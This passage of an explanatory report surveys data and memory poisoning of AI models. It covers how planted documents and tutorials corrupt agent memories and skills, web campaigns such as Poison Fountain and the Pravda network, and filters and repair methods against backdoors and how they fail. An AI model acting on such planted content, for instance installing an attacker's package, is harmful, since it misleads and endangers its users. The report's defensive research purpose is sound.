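The last column isn't directly comparable with the others because its runs mixed several kinds of task, which weakens the attack by itself. But the earlier conversations clearly weakened it too. With the same mixed tasks, Letta retrieved poison in 55.7% of later sessions when its memory started empty, compared with 7.9% when it was already full of other material. Only a few entries go into the prompt, so clean material dilutes this kind of poison much more than it seems to dilute a backdoor in the weights. Low rates per task can still add up. Memora's rate was 5.3% per task, but the attack succeeded at least once in 45.2% of the runs.

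A document can poison an agent's memory without looking malicious. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with payment instructions that are valid only until the end of June. The agent saves the instructions without the date and in July sends money to an obsolete account. In 310 such cases, run on 24 combinations of agent software, memory and model, the harmful content stayed in memory 84.2% of the time and led to the harmful result 50.3% of the time. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside documents also caused commercial assistants (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) to store invented memories about their users.

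### When the agent rewrites the poison as its own note

Suppose Pell reads the attacker's tutorial and writes in its memory, "For spreadsheets, tallybrook works well." A week later, it summarises its notes on office software and includes tallybrook. The summary contains no web address or suspicious wording. *MemLineage* (2026) explains that a digital signature doesn't help here, because it proves that the agent wrote the entry but doesn't show what the agent had been reading. Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, calls this mixing of untrusted and trusted material "trust laundering" in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026).

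The process can reinforce itself. If Pell retrieves the summary, recommends tallybrook again and saves that answer, the next search finds several entries that appear to agree. In the *MemoryDojo* tests by Yang and colleagues, 63% of A-MEM's poisoned retrievals with refined poison included at least one entry that appeared or changed after the original poisoned entries were written, compared with 40% for plain poison. An operator who deleted only the original entries would have missed these later ones.

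Some agents also turn past experience into skills, which are reusable procedures or programs. *SkillJack* (2026) studies how poisoned experience becomes a separate skill, and *EVOMAL* (2026) examines coding agents that write an attacker's code into their own library of tools. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that when such agents improve a skill, they treat every step that ran without an error as correct and build the next version around it. Installing tallybrook causes no error, so the agent would keep that step.

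However, attacks are harder here. *SkillPoison* (2026) notes that an attack may work on a single task without accumulating into a lasting skill, which is consistent with the low success rates *Zombie Agents* reports when the agent distilled its experience.

### When the planted file is a program

An agent or a data-loading program may also download malicious code that runs automatically. Installing a package such as tallybrook can run its code at once. Loading some model archives can also run code, because they use Python's pickle format, which allows a file to contain commands. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a flaw in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code (CVE-2025-59536). The flaw let a malicious code repository run shell commands when the agent started, before the user was asked whether to trust the repository.

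This is an ordinary software compromise, because the code works regardless of what the model has learned or retrieved. As with other software, operators should install security updates, open untrusted files in an isolated environment and load model weights from formats that contain only data. After an attack, they should remove the program, replace any passwords it could have read and check the agent's notes. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* warns that a malicious add-on may write into the instruction files that an agent reads when it starts, and those lines remain after the add-on is removed.

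### Labelling and screening what goes in

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* reports that most agents store whatever the model selects, without checking it first. A simple improvement is to label each entry with its source. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) records which agent wrote an entry, the channel it came through, the agent's trust level at the time, and every later change to the entry.

A system can then use the label to limit trust. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) finds that attackers can fool a score based on content alone, since a confident tone earns high trust. It proposes the rule

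trust = min(trust in the source, trust in the content)

and carries the limit over into entries that the agent derives from others. To take made-up values, suppose Pell gives web pages a source score of 0.3. A polished tutorial with a content score of 0.95 then still gets 0.3, and Pell's own note about the tutorial can't rise above that. The limit applies equally to honest tutorials, though, so an agent that learns mostly from the web would distrust most of what it knows.

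Screening by content is less reliable. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag their attack requests. With a prompt written for the medical attack, it caught 131 of the 135 attack requests in the patient test but none of the 135 sent to the shopping agent. With a general prompt, it caught 123 in the patient test and 53 in the shopping test, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless patient requests.

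*Hidden in Memory* reports better results from classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity while it reads. They scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. One way of transferring the signal to other models scored 0.74 to 0.85, while another did no better than guessing.

A system can also check a memory entry when the agent is about to act on it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) compares several such checks. One allows a risky action if the memory contains words such as "user-confirmed", which an attacker can include in the planted text. The paper's own design records the source of each memory and checks that source before the action. Pell could then mention tallybrook based on a web page but would need better support before installing it.

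### Deleting, rebuilding and restoring

If the operator knows which entry is poisoned, deleting it usually works. In *MemPoison* (2026), deleting the known poison from the store and repeating the search made more than 90% of the corrupted answers clean. *MemSecBench*, by Chen and colleagues, set a harder task. It gave poisoned agents a neutral prompt that did not identify the harmful memory, and counted a repair only if it also preserved the useful ones. The agents succeeded in 56.1% of cases.

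Source labels make it easier to find the right entries. The developers of *memorywire* (2026), a common format for memory operations, planted 30 poisoned entries of five kinds and compared seven ways of cleaning up. They scored each with

score = [2 × E × U / (E + U)] × R

where E measures how much poison the procedure removed, U how much useful memory it kept, and R how well it prevented the poison from returning. Doing nothing makes E zero and wiping the whole store makes U zero, so both score 0. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored 0.64, the best result. A set of content detectors scored 0.036, because they looked for the marks of injected commands and leaked secrets, and the poison consisted of plausible false facts. Deletion by source removed four of the five kinds of poison but not the "entangled" kind.

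Entries based on other entries need more care. Suppose Pell's summary of office software draws on the attacker's tutorial and two honest ones. Deleting only the stored tutorial leaves tallybrook in the summary, but deleting the summary as well loses good advice. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests a repair that follows recorded links from the deleted source, removes every summary based on it and rewrites each one from the remaining sources. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes a similar method and warns that summaries can make deletion spread too far. If an agent reads one broad summary before every answer, nearly all of its later entries depend on everything in that summary.

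Such a repair works only if the system recorded the links when it wrote the entries. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that systems lose these links when they compress their notes into summaries without keeping a record of them. Searching for "tallybrook" would find some of the remaining poison, but not a skill that fetches the package through a differently named script.

Copies of a memory can also survive its deletion. *Forget the Lineage* reports that version 2.2.1 of mem0 writes the text of a deleted memory into a history table, and that backups keep everything. These copies are harmless until some process reads or restores them. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) studies memory systems that keep records after marking them as revoked. Marking these records is not enough, because the search also has to exclude them.

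If the links are missing, the operator can restore the whole memory from an older copy. Suppose the tutorial entered Pell's memory on 3 March and the operator discovers it on 20 March. Restoring the copy from 2 March removes the tutorial and everything Pell derived from it, including the skill if the copy also covers the skill library. It also erases more than two weeks of legitimate notes. If the operator kept the original conversations, they can run them through the agent again, leaving out the tutorial and any replies based on it. This takes far fewer resources than retraining a model, but the operator must know when the poison arrived, and an entry that stays dormant for months until a particular question triggers it may be in every backup.

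*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) tries to repair an agent's memory by weakening suspect entries and then gradually restoring the benign ones. Without the restoration step, a medical agent's accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 85.0% at the best setting.

These repairs are enough only if the poison is still confined to Pell's memory. If the developer has meanwhile trained Pell on conversations in which it recommended tallybrook, the recommendation may also be in the weights, and cleaning the memory will not remove it from there.

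## What has been observed outside the laboratory?

People have published text meant to corrupt AI models, and some of it has reached a public training dataset. It is much less certain that any of it has changed a deployed model. Reports about poisoned AI often treat these claims as one, although each needs its own evidence. Anyone can check whether a planted page exists, and a researcher can search a public dataset for a copy. To show that the page changed a model, researchers must also rule out other explanations, such as the model having retrieved the page through a search engine while answering.

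### Artists and site owners who poison on purpose

Some people say openly that they publish poisoned data. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and identified 3,312 actions against AI. They classed only 4.6% of these as data poisoning, but counted Nightshade, the best-known poisoning tool, under the far more common category of "image cloaking".

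Nightshade alters a picture in ways that people hardly notice but that mislead an image generator trained on it. According to work cited in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, people downloaded the tool 250,000 times within five days of its release in January 2024, and fewer than 100 altered pictures can corrupt the image generator Stable Diffusion XL's response to a chosen prompt. Such protection weakens if the developer adapts the training or simply upscales the pictures first. Many potential users know this, and 77.4% of 252 Reddit threads that mentioned Nightshade included doubts about whether it works.

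Artists object that AI companies imitate their styles, train on their work without consent and threaten their livelihoods. Site owners want a say in who copies their pages, but a robots.txt file is only a request, which crawlers can ignore. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, which runs security services for websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers. One defence of Nightshade is that an artist who alters her own pictures does not affect a developer who doesn't use them. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* accepts the grievance but warns of harm to others, especially where hospitals, banks or government agencies train systems on narrower data with fewer checks. That objection seems stronger against false facts and faulty code, which people may also read and use, than against altered pictures.

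Some site owners use crawler tarpits, which answer a crawler with an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste its time. When the CISPA researchers tested a crawler on an ordinary site, it ran out of pages after 395 requests. On their own copy of a tarpit called Iocaine, it still had 5,053 addresses waiting when they stopped it at 1,500 requests. Another tarpit, Nepenthes, fills its pages using a Markov chain, a simple program that chooses each word based on the words just before it. The phrases sound normal, but the page as a whole makes no sense.

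Poison Fountain is a service built to corrupt training data. Participating site owners set their web servers to forward crawlers' requests to the service, which returns newly generated text or code with deliberate errors. Between February and June 2026 its developer announced 11 new versions, and each took effect without any action by the site owners. The developer also wrote more than half of the posts in the service's Reddit community, so Poison Fountain looks more like one person's project than a mass movement.

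### What reached Common Crawl and FineWeb

The CISPA researchers checked whether crawlers collect this material. They gathered 173 possible addresses from Reddit and kept the eight that community members had disclosed as serving generated content. They then downloaded every copy of those addresses' pages in Common Crawl's six snapshots from January to June 2026 and found tool output from three of the eight.

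| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's self-built tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The other five sites had mundane problems. For example, one blocked AI crawlers, and another built its pages with scripts, which Common Crawl doesn't run. The developers of the three tools run all three successful sites, and the one independent Poison Fountain site on the list did not appear in Common Crawl. But the archive contains more than these 564 documents. The researchers found another 4,353 on two sites belonging to Iocaine's developer and excluded them because no Reddit post had disclosed those addresses.

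They then looked for the output in FineWeb, a released pretraining dataset built from Common Crawl. FineWeb's data ends in June 2025, so only output from Nepenthes could have reached it. Common Crawl had captured 53 Nepenthes pages in 2025. They searched the FineWeb documents from two of the 2025 crawls, which had captured 36 of those pages, and found one page among more than 443 million documents. It contains the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. Its capture time matches Common Crawl's record to the second.

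One nonsense page among hundreds of millions is harmless, but it confirms that content can pass all the way from a live website into a released dataset, which HalfLife could only estimate from simulated comments. One page is also about what one would expect, since the researchers' reconstruction of FineWeb's pipeline kept 3.0% of the archived Nepenthes pages, and 3.0% of 36 is 1.1.

### Filters that judge form

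The CISPA researchers checked a sample of Poison Fountain's output by hand for invented or misused programming functions, false facts and broken logic. Of 322 documents, 219 (68.0%) had at least one such defect. The rate was 66.5% for code and 69.6% for text. One news report described a game played by the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that does not exist. One program had two branches swapped, so it failed to save whenever there was something to save.

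The curation pipeline of StarCoder2, an open code model, kept 93.6% of the code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered files from GitHub. The pipeline checks for such things as duplicates, overly long lines and automatically generated files, but doesn't check what the program does. Of the audited code that it kept, 65.2% was defective, almost the same share as before filtering. StarCoder2 learns from shared repositories, while Poison Fountain serves code to web crawlers, so someone would still have to upload the code. A tool called Slopinator already automates the uploading.

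Results for text depended on the pipeline. The table shows the share of documents that three public pipelines kept.

| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The comparison with unfiltered pages overstates how well Poison Fountain text passes the filters, because only 28.1% of those pages are in English. Among the pages that passed the language check, FineWeb kept 33.2% and C4 kept 46.8%. FineWeb therefore removes Poison Fountain text more often than ordinary English pages. Nearly all of the removals result from a rule that most words must contain a letter, not from the text's errors. Most of the text imitates technical documentation, and the same rule removes an even larger share of the real documentation.

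The researchers rebuilt a tarpit and filled its pages with meaningless text from a Markov chain. FineWeb's pipeline kept 91.9% of the pages, but only 16.4% when the researchers removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs. A full stop is a reasonable clue that a page contains prose rather than menus and links, but it isn't evidence that the prose is true. Filters trained to recognise quality can also fail. The one used for DCLM-baseline, applied on its own, accepted 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text and only 11.2% of real English pages.

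The CISPA researchers did not train a model on the output, so their findings don't show that it would change a model's behavior. The 564 documents outnumber the 250 that planted a backdoor in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, but those 250 all paired the same trigger with the same response. Each defect that the CISPA researchers confirmed in Poison Fountain's output appeared only once in 2,000 collected documents. Such output could make a model slightly worse in general, but it contains no consistent backdoor for the model to learn.

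### The Pravda network in the training data

The Pravda network is a group of websites that repeatedly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year.

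Few people read the network's sites. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that one of the English sites averages 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project inferred that the network probably writes for AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow whose stories the network spreads, told a meeting there in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI". His claim and the small readership suggest that the network intends to influence AI models, but propagandists also have reasons to exaggerate their influence and inflate their output.

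The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched Common Crawl for the network's pages. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that DFRLab found about 40,000 English-language items by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. That would be 0.002% of one two-billion-page Common Crawl release. DFRLab argues that this concentration will almost certainly skew answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That is plausible for obscure claims, but DFRLab did not test whether the pages remain after data curation. Some developers now filter out the network's domains, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports for one open language model.

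DFRLab also tested whether a model had memorised propaganda. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the first sentence of an article and checked whether the model continued with the original text. The model's knowledge cutoff is December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so DFRLab had to use other material. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023.

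The same test produced no text from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab concludes that a model won't necessarily train on a page just because it has been archived. But the model may have trained on the Doppelgänger pages without memorising them, since models tend to recite text that appears many times in their training data. And even though Llama recited the RT article, a chatbot based on it might not tell a user that the article's claims are true.

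### A third of the answers, or a twentieth?

In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. Testers asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if it were true, and as a propagandist trying to get the chatbot to write misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, refuted it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in the rest.

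The well-known figure of one third doesn't measure how often the network caused an error. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers linked to the network's false stories, and some of those 56 refuted the claim. At least 95 of the answers that repeated a claim therefore had no such link, although two of the chatbots never cite sources. The network also copies its stories from elsewhere, so a chatbot could have picked up a claim from the original publisher.

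*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower rate. In April 2025 the researchers put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each one four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda site to support a false claim. The rate isn't directly comparable with NewsGuard's because Alyukov and colleagues asked no loaded questions and tested fewer chatbots. They also object that NewsGuard did not publish all of its questions and counted some answers that had flagged the claim as doubtful.

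Alyukov and colleagues attribute the chatbots' citations of the network's sites to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. All 34 citations came in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Broad questions that the mainstream press had covered, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, produced none. The researchers argue that if the network had influenced the chatbots generally, its sites should have appeared in answers to both kinds of question.

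The pattern of citations supports Alyukov and colleagues, but it doesn't explain Gemini's errors. Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers (about 14 of the 21 cases), yet it never cited a Pravda site, so its errors must have come from something else, such as other pages, its weights or guessing. A data void also doesn't rule out deliberate poisoning, since an attacker can fill one on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network does this, because it translates everything it finds instead of concentrating on neglected subjects. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without aiming at them.

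### How live search confounds the tests

Neither team could tell whether the network had changed the chatbots' weights. In their methodological appendix, Alyukov and colleagues explain that all four chatbots had web search and decided when to use it. A false answer could therefore come from training or from a page the chatbot had just opened. NewsGuard wrote of "retrieved data", and one of its examples strongly suggests live search. In a test published on 6 March 2025, a chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February. A developer is unlikely to have collected the article, trained a model on it and released the model in two weeks.

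Later changes in the error rate are ambiguous in the same way. Mezha, a Ukrainian news site, reports that in NewsGuard's regular tests the share of false claims that chatbots repeated rose from 18% to 35% in a year. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi attributes the rise to chatbots now using live search results to answer questions they used to decline. The number of false answers can therefore rise without any new poisoning of the models' weights.

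In April 2026 NewsGuard tested Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, with 20 questions that ordinary users might ask about pro-Kremlin falsehoods. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, report that Claude repeated the false claim in three of its answers. Its sources across the whole test included RT and three Pravda sites. They treat this as a sharp deterioration, but three answers are too few to establish a trend. One expert they interviewed suggested that news reports exposing the Pravda network may push its sites up the search rankings by linking to them, a cause unrelated to training.

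Search can also protect a chatbot when better sources are available. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 test with 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. Six chatbots with web access refuted the false claim about three quarters of the time, and they left false claims entirely unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. After NPR sent Microsoft examples of failed summaries from its search engine, Bing, those searches stopped producing summaries, a kind of repair a company can make without changing a model's weights.

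A tester can separate the two causes by asking the same questions with search switched off. If Pell recommends tallybrook only when it can search, the poison is in the pages it retrieves. If it still recommends tallybrook without search, the tester should compare it with a version trained before the attacker's pages appeared and check whether its other recommendations changed too. Outsiders can run these tests on open models, but a company may not let them switch off search or use an old version.

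### State media and biased answers

The best evidence that web text has influenced deployed models concerns ordinary state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined searches of open training data, training experiments and tests of commercial models. They found that chatbots gave more favourable answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English. Across countries, answers were more pro-government in the languages of places with less media freedom. They acknowledge that this last result is only a correlation. Other differences between languages could contribute to it.

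*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* describes an experiment that tested the cause directly by further pretraining Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion weights, on 6,400 articles scripted by the Chinese state. The trained model answered questions in Chinese about China more favourably than the original in roughly 80% of comparisons. Further training on general web text also moved the answers in that direction, though less, so the scripts don't account for the whole shift. The experiment doesn't show how strong the effect would be if the articles made up a tiny part of a normal training set.

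A state that dictates what its newspapers print may be trying to influence only its citizens, so this influence is not necessarily a deliberate attack on AI. It is also a general bias rather than a backdoor.

### Has anyone confirmed a backdoor planted through the web?

None of these studies documents a backdoor planted in a deployed model through web pages. Tay isn't an example either, since its users' abuse was public and its weights may not have changed. But NewsGuard, NPR, and Alyukov and colleagues asked about known falsehoods, and DFRLab tested whether a model could recite known articles, so all of them would have missed a backdoor with an unusual trigger. Their not finding one is therefore only weak evidence that no such backdoor exists.

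A convincing case of poisoning would need the planted pages, proof that the developer trained on them, and a trigger that works on the resulting model but not on a similar one trained without those pages. An outsider who suspects an attack can look for the pages and try triggers, but proof of what went into training is much harder to get because the companies that run commercial crawlers don't publish what they fetch or keep.

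## Can poisoned data be caught before the model learns from it?

Unlike an outside investigator, a developer has the collected pages and can examine them before training. When a page arrives, the developer can check whether it has changed since someone last vouched for it. The developer can then filter out suspicious groups of documents and use a language model to rewrite the rest. Some of these methods stop particular attacks very well, but researchers have tested most of them on labelled images or small fine-tuning datasets, and they are poorly suited to web text.

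### Has the page changed?

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single letter or pixel produces a different code, and there is no known practical way to make another file with the same code. If a dataset's maker publishes a hash next to each web address, people who download the dataset can discard any file that doesn't match. This stops an attacker who buys an expired domain and serves new pictures, as long as the maker computed the hashes before the purchase and people check them. People often skip this check. Two older datasets of faces already came with hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. They have since added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made 75% of the requests to the domains they bought.

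Harmless changes to an image also make a hash check fail. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of CC3M with a 2023 download. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still had their original hash. A strict check would therefore discard 62% of the available images, most of which had probably just been resized or recompressed. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes and would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's hash.

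Wikipedia needs a different defence, because the attacker's edit is really on the page when the copying program arrives. Carlini and colleagues suggest copying the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that nobody can predict when the program will reach a given article. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so a malicious edit would be in place at the right moment with a probability of about

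2.5 / 24 = 10%

The 10% for random ordering is higher than the 6.5% estimated for a well-timed edit with no defence. But the 10% is a simple average and the 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate, so comparing them doesn't show how much random ordering would help.

Another suggested defence is to hold each snapshot back for a day, then apply any corrections trusted moderators have made in the meantime. Allowing a day for corrections instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. The corrections should come only from trusted moderators because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text. Both the delay and random ordering are weaker for rarely read articles and small language editions. Random ordering is also weaker against someone who keeps restoring an edit from new accounts.

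Common Crawl has no equivalent of these defences. Carlini and colleagues point out that it has no moderators and no trusted original to compare a page with, and that an honest page may change completely between two visits. A developer can still compare snapshots and look more closely at sudden changes, such as an old cooking site filling with software advice. But the site may have an honest new owner, and if Pell's attacker publishes the tallybrook tutorials on a new site, there is no earlier version to compare.

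Carlini and colleagues also mention checking whether sources agree, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. For text, a similar rule would exclude many true but obscure facts, and the Pravda network could easily pass it because it repeats the same stories across many sites.

### What official guidance and the law ask for

*AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends keeping a signed log of where data came from and every later change, which can be added to but not silently altered. Whoever revises a dataset should sign the new version. Organisations should check data for malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in, and retest the system whenever new data or user feedback enters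 the model. For a system like Cursor's coding agent, which has a new checkpoint every five hours, that would mean almost continuous testing.

These measures mainly protect data after somebody has accepted it. If Pell's developer signs a crawl that already contains the tallybrook tutorials, the signature protects the tutorials too. NSA also advises asking suppliers to certify that their datasets and models are free of known compromised data, but a supplier can honestly certify a dataset whose poison nobody has discovered. The guidance tells organisations to use authoritative sources as far as possible. That suits its main audience, such as defence contractors and power grid operators, better than a laboratory that trains on billions of strangers' pages. The guidance's log would still help such a laboratory find every page from a source that later turns out to be malicious.

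In a taxonomy that NIST (2025) published as part of its voluntary guidelines, Vassilev and colleagues warn that defences against misleading inputs to finished models have often worked against weak attackers but failed once someone designed an attack around them. The warning applies equally to data filters. NIST therefore asks researchers to test defences against attackers who know about them and adapt.

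Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to take suitable measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. If such a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must also limit the risk that the system's biased outputs shape what it learns next. The article does not set a minimum detection rate or prescribe a particular filter.

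### Looking for unusual groups

The classic statistical filters examine how a network represents each training example internally, as a list of numbers. To get these lists, the developer first trains a trial network on the suspect data. If the network has learned a backdoor, it probably treats all the examples with the trigger similarly, and their lists may be distinguishable from the rest.

Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, gives example i the score

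score(i) = [(r(i) − average of r) · v]²

Here r(i) is the example's list of numbers, and v is the top singular vector, the direction in which the lists vary most after subtracting their average. The developer removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model.

As a made-up example, suppose a class contains 98 clean examples and two poisoned ones. The clean examples are scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the poisoned ones both lie 10 units out in the same direction. The poisoned pair raises the variance in that direction from about 1 to about 3, so v points towards them. The poisoned examples each score about 96, while a typical clean example scores about 1.

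Activation clustering divides the examples of each class into two groups and treats the smaller group as poisoned. SPECTRE improves on another method, spectral signatures, by first estimating what clean data look like and rescaling the data accordingly, which makes unusual directions stand out.

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested activation clustering and SPECTRE on four backdoors in a set of 50,000 small photographs. For each backdoor, the attacker had altered 1% of the photographs and left their labels correct. The table gives the attack success rate after the developer removed the suspicious photographs and trained a new network.

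| Backdoor | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 89.2% | 89.6% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 93.8% | 56.1% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 93.8% | 76.1% |

Activation clustering nearly eliminated the first backdoor but had almost no effect on the other three, so a developer who doesn't know which attack to expect can't rely on it.

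### Why web text is harder

Photographs in these tests come in labelled classes, so the filter can look for dog pictures that differ from the other dog pictures. Pretraining text has no such classes, and it contains many small groups that stand apart for harmless reasons, such as chess notation or poems in Icelandic. A filter that always removes the smaller group would remove these too. Training a trial network first takes little compute for small photographs but could double the compute needed for a pretraining run, unless a much smaller trial network gives useful results.

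The poison's tiny share is an even greater obstacle for spectral signatures. Suppose 250 of 200 million documents are poisoned and all lie at the same distance from the average, in a direction in which clean documents have a standard deviation of 1. For the poison to add as much variance in that direction as the clean documents have,

share × distance² = 1

distance = 1/√0.00000125 ≈ 894

To be detected, the 250 poisoned documents would have to lie almost 900 standard deviations from the clean ones. Dividing the crawl into topics would help. If all 250 belonged to a topic with 10,000 documents in total, about 6 standard deviations would be enough. But the attacker can spread the poison over many topics.

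Poison can also be effective without leaving a visible trace. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, analysed a simplified model that behaves like a very wide neural network. The trace in this case is how strongly the model's error curves in one direction when the input changes slightly. For a cluster of poisoned examples, it comes to

trace = (r² / ℓ⁴) × (effect of the poison)²

where r is the distance between the poisoned examples and the input the attacker wants to affect, and ℓ is the distance over which the model treats inputs as similar. If ℓ is 1 and r shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, the same effect leaves a trace 25 times smaller. In image networks, too, Granziol found doses at which the attack already worked but the trace was not yet visible. This curvature is not what spectral signatures measures, however, so the proof doesn't establish that the older filter must miss the same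 poison.

Instead of looking at the documents, a developer can look at what they do to the model, by keeping a trusted test set and measuring

harm of a batch = error after training on it − error before

and rejecting any batch that does too much harm. This would suit the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, which made the filter worse at ordinary mail. It would miss the backdoor in Pell unless the trusted set happened to contain "copper heron". It can also reject honest data that causes some catastrophic forgetting.

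### Starting from a few known poisons

An investigator who has already found some poisoned examples can search for others like them. Han and colleagues built their own method, SAGE, on this idea. They assume that experts have verified just 22 of the 50,000 photographs: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a separate collection of pictures measures how similar every other photograph is to these 22. The estimated probability that a photograph is poisoned is

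sum of e^(τ × similarity) over the known poisons / the same sum over all 22 examples

where τ sets how much the closest matches count. For illustration, let τ be 13 and suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.9 to both known poisons. If its similarity to each of the 20 clean pictures is 0.5, the estimate is 95%. If it is 0.8, the estimate drops to 27%. SAGE removes everything at 50% or above.

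Han and colleagues first tested SAGE on attacks that have no trigger and make the network misclassify one particular picture. In every setting, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned photographs. It removed 1.5% to 2.0% of the data, and between a third and a half of the removed photographs were clean. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. A rival method also held one of the attacks to 5%, but it had to discard about 20,000 photographs, compared with about 900 for SAGE.

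Backdoors were harder to stop. SAGE reduced the success rates of the four in the table to 13.1%, 27.2%, 46.2% and 34.0%, in the same order. Narcissus succeeded slightly more often under SAGE than under the two older filters, but SAGE did much better against the other three. Han and colleagues say SAGE "effectively suppresses" these attacks, which is too strong when one still works nearly half the time. On a second dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisons, though the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%, or from six successes to two in 20 trials.

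The weak point is obtaining the verified examples. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of poisoned pictures of this kind, so finding the first two could take a long time. An attacker could also make the poisons less alike, which Han and colleagues did not test. SAGE has been tried only on images, but the method should carry over best to a campaign that someone has already exposed. If Pell's developer finds two of the tallybrook tutorials, it would be sensible to search for similar pages next.

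### Rewriting everything

Rewriting all the training data avoids having to decide which examples are poisoned. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) match each training example with similar ones from a trusted collection, then ask a language model to rewrite it using those as a guide. They tested the method against five backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, in four models with 1 to 8 billion weights.

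| Treatment of the fine-tuning data | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| Paraphrasing | 41.0% |
| Rewriting with safety instructions | 40.2% |
| Rewriting with safety instructions and trusted examples | 30.7% |

Halloran and Bhatt describe the last result as a 58.8% improvement, which is the relative reduction from 74.6%. On average, nearly a third of the triggered prompts still worked, with rates ranging from 16.5% in one model to 44.6% in another. They also prove that trusted examples make a harmless rewrite more likely, but their proof doesn't establish how likely it is. The method also reduced attacks without a trigger by 55% on average, compared with 23% for rewriting without trusted examples.

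In their timing test, the whole process took 38.5% longer than with no defence. The slowdown would be larger in pretraining, because developers typically go through most pretraining text only once or a few times, while the models in the test went through the data five times. One round of rewriting took 1.13 minutes, and the five rounds of training took 4.38 minutes, or roughly 0.9 minutes each. Rewriting a whole crawl with a model as large as the one in training could therefore more than double the computing time.

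Rewriting is also more likely to remove text that the rewriting model can identify as wrong. A tutorial that recommends tallybrook for spreadsheets looks like ordinary advice, unlike a response that explains how to commit a crime. As in the paraphrasing tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting might break the link to "copper heron" but leave Pell with a general tendency to recommend tallybrook.

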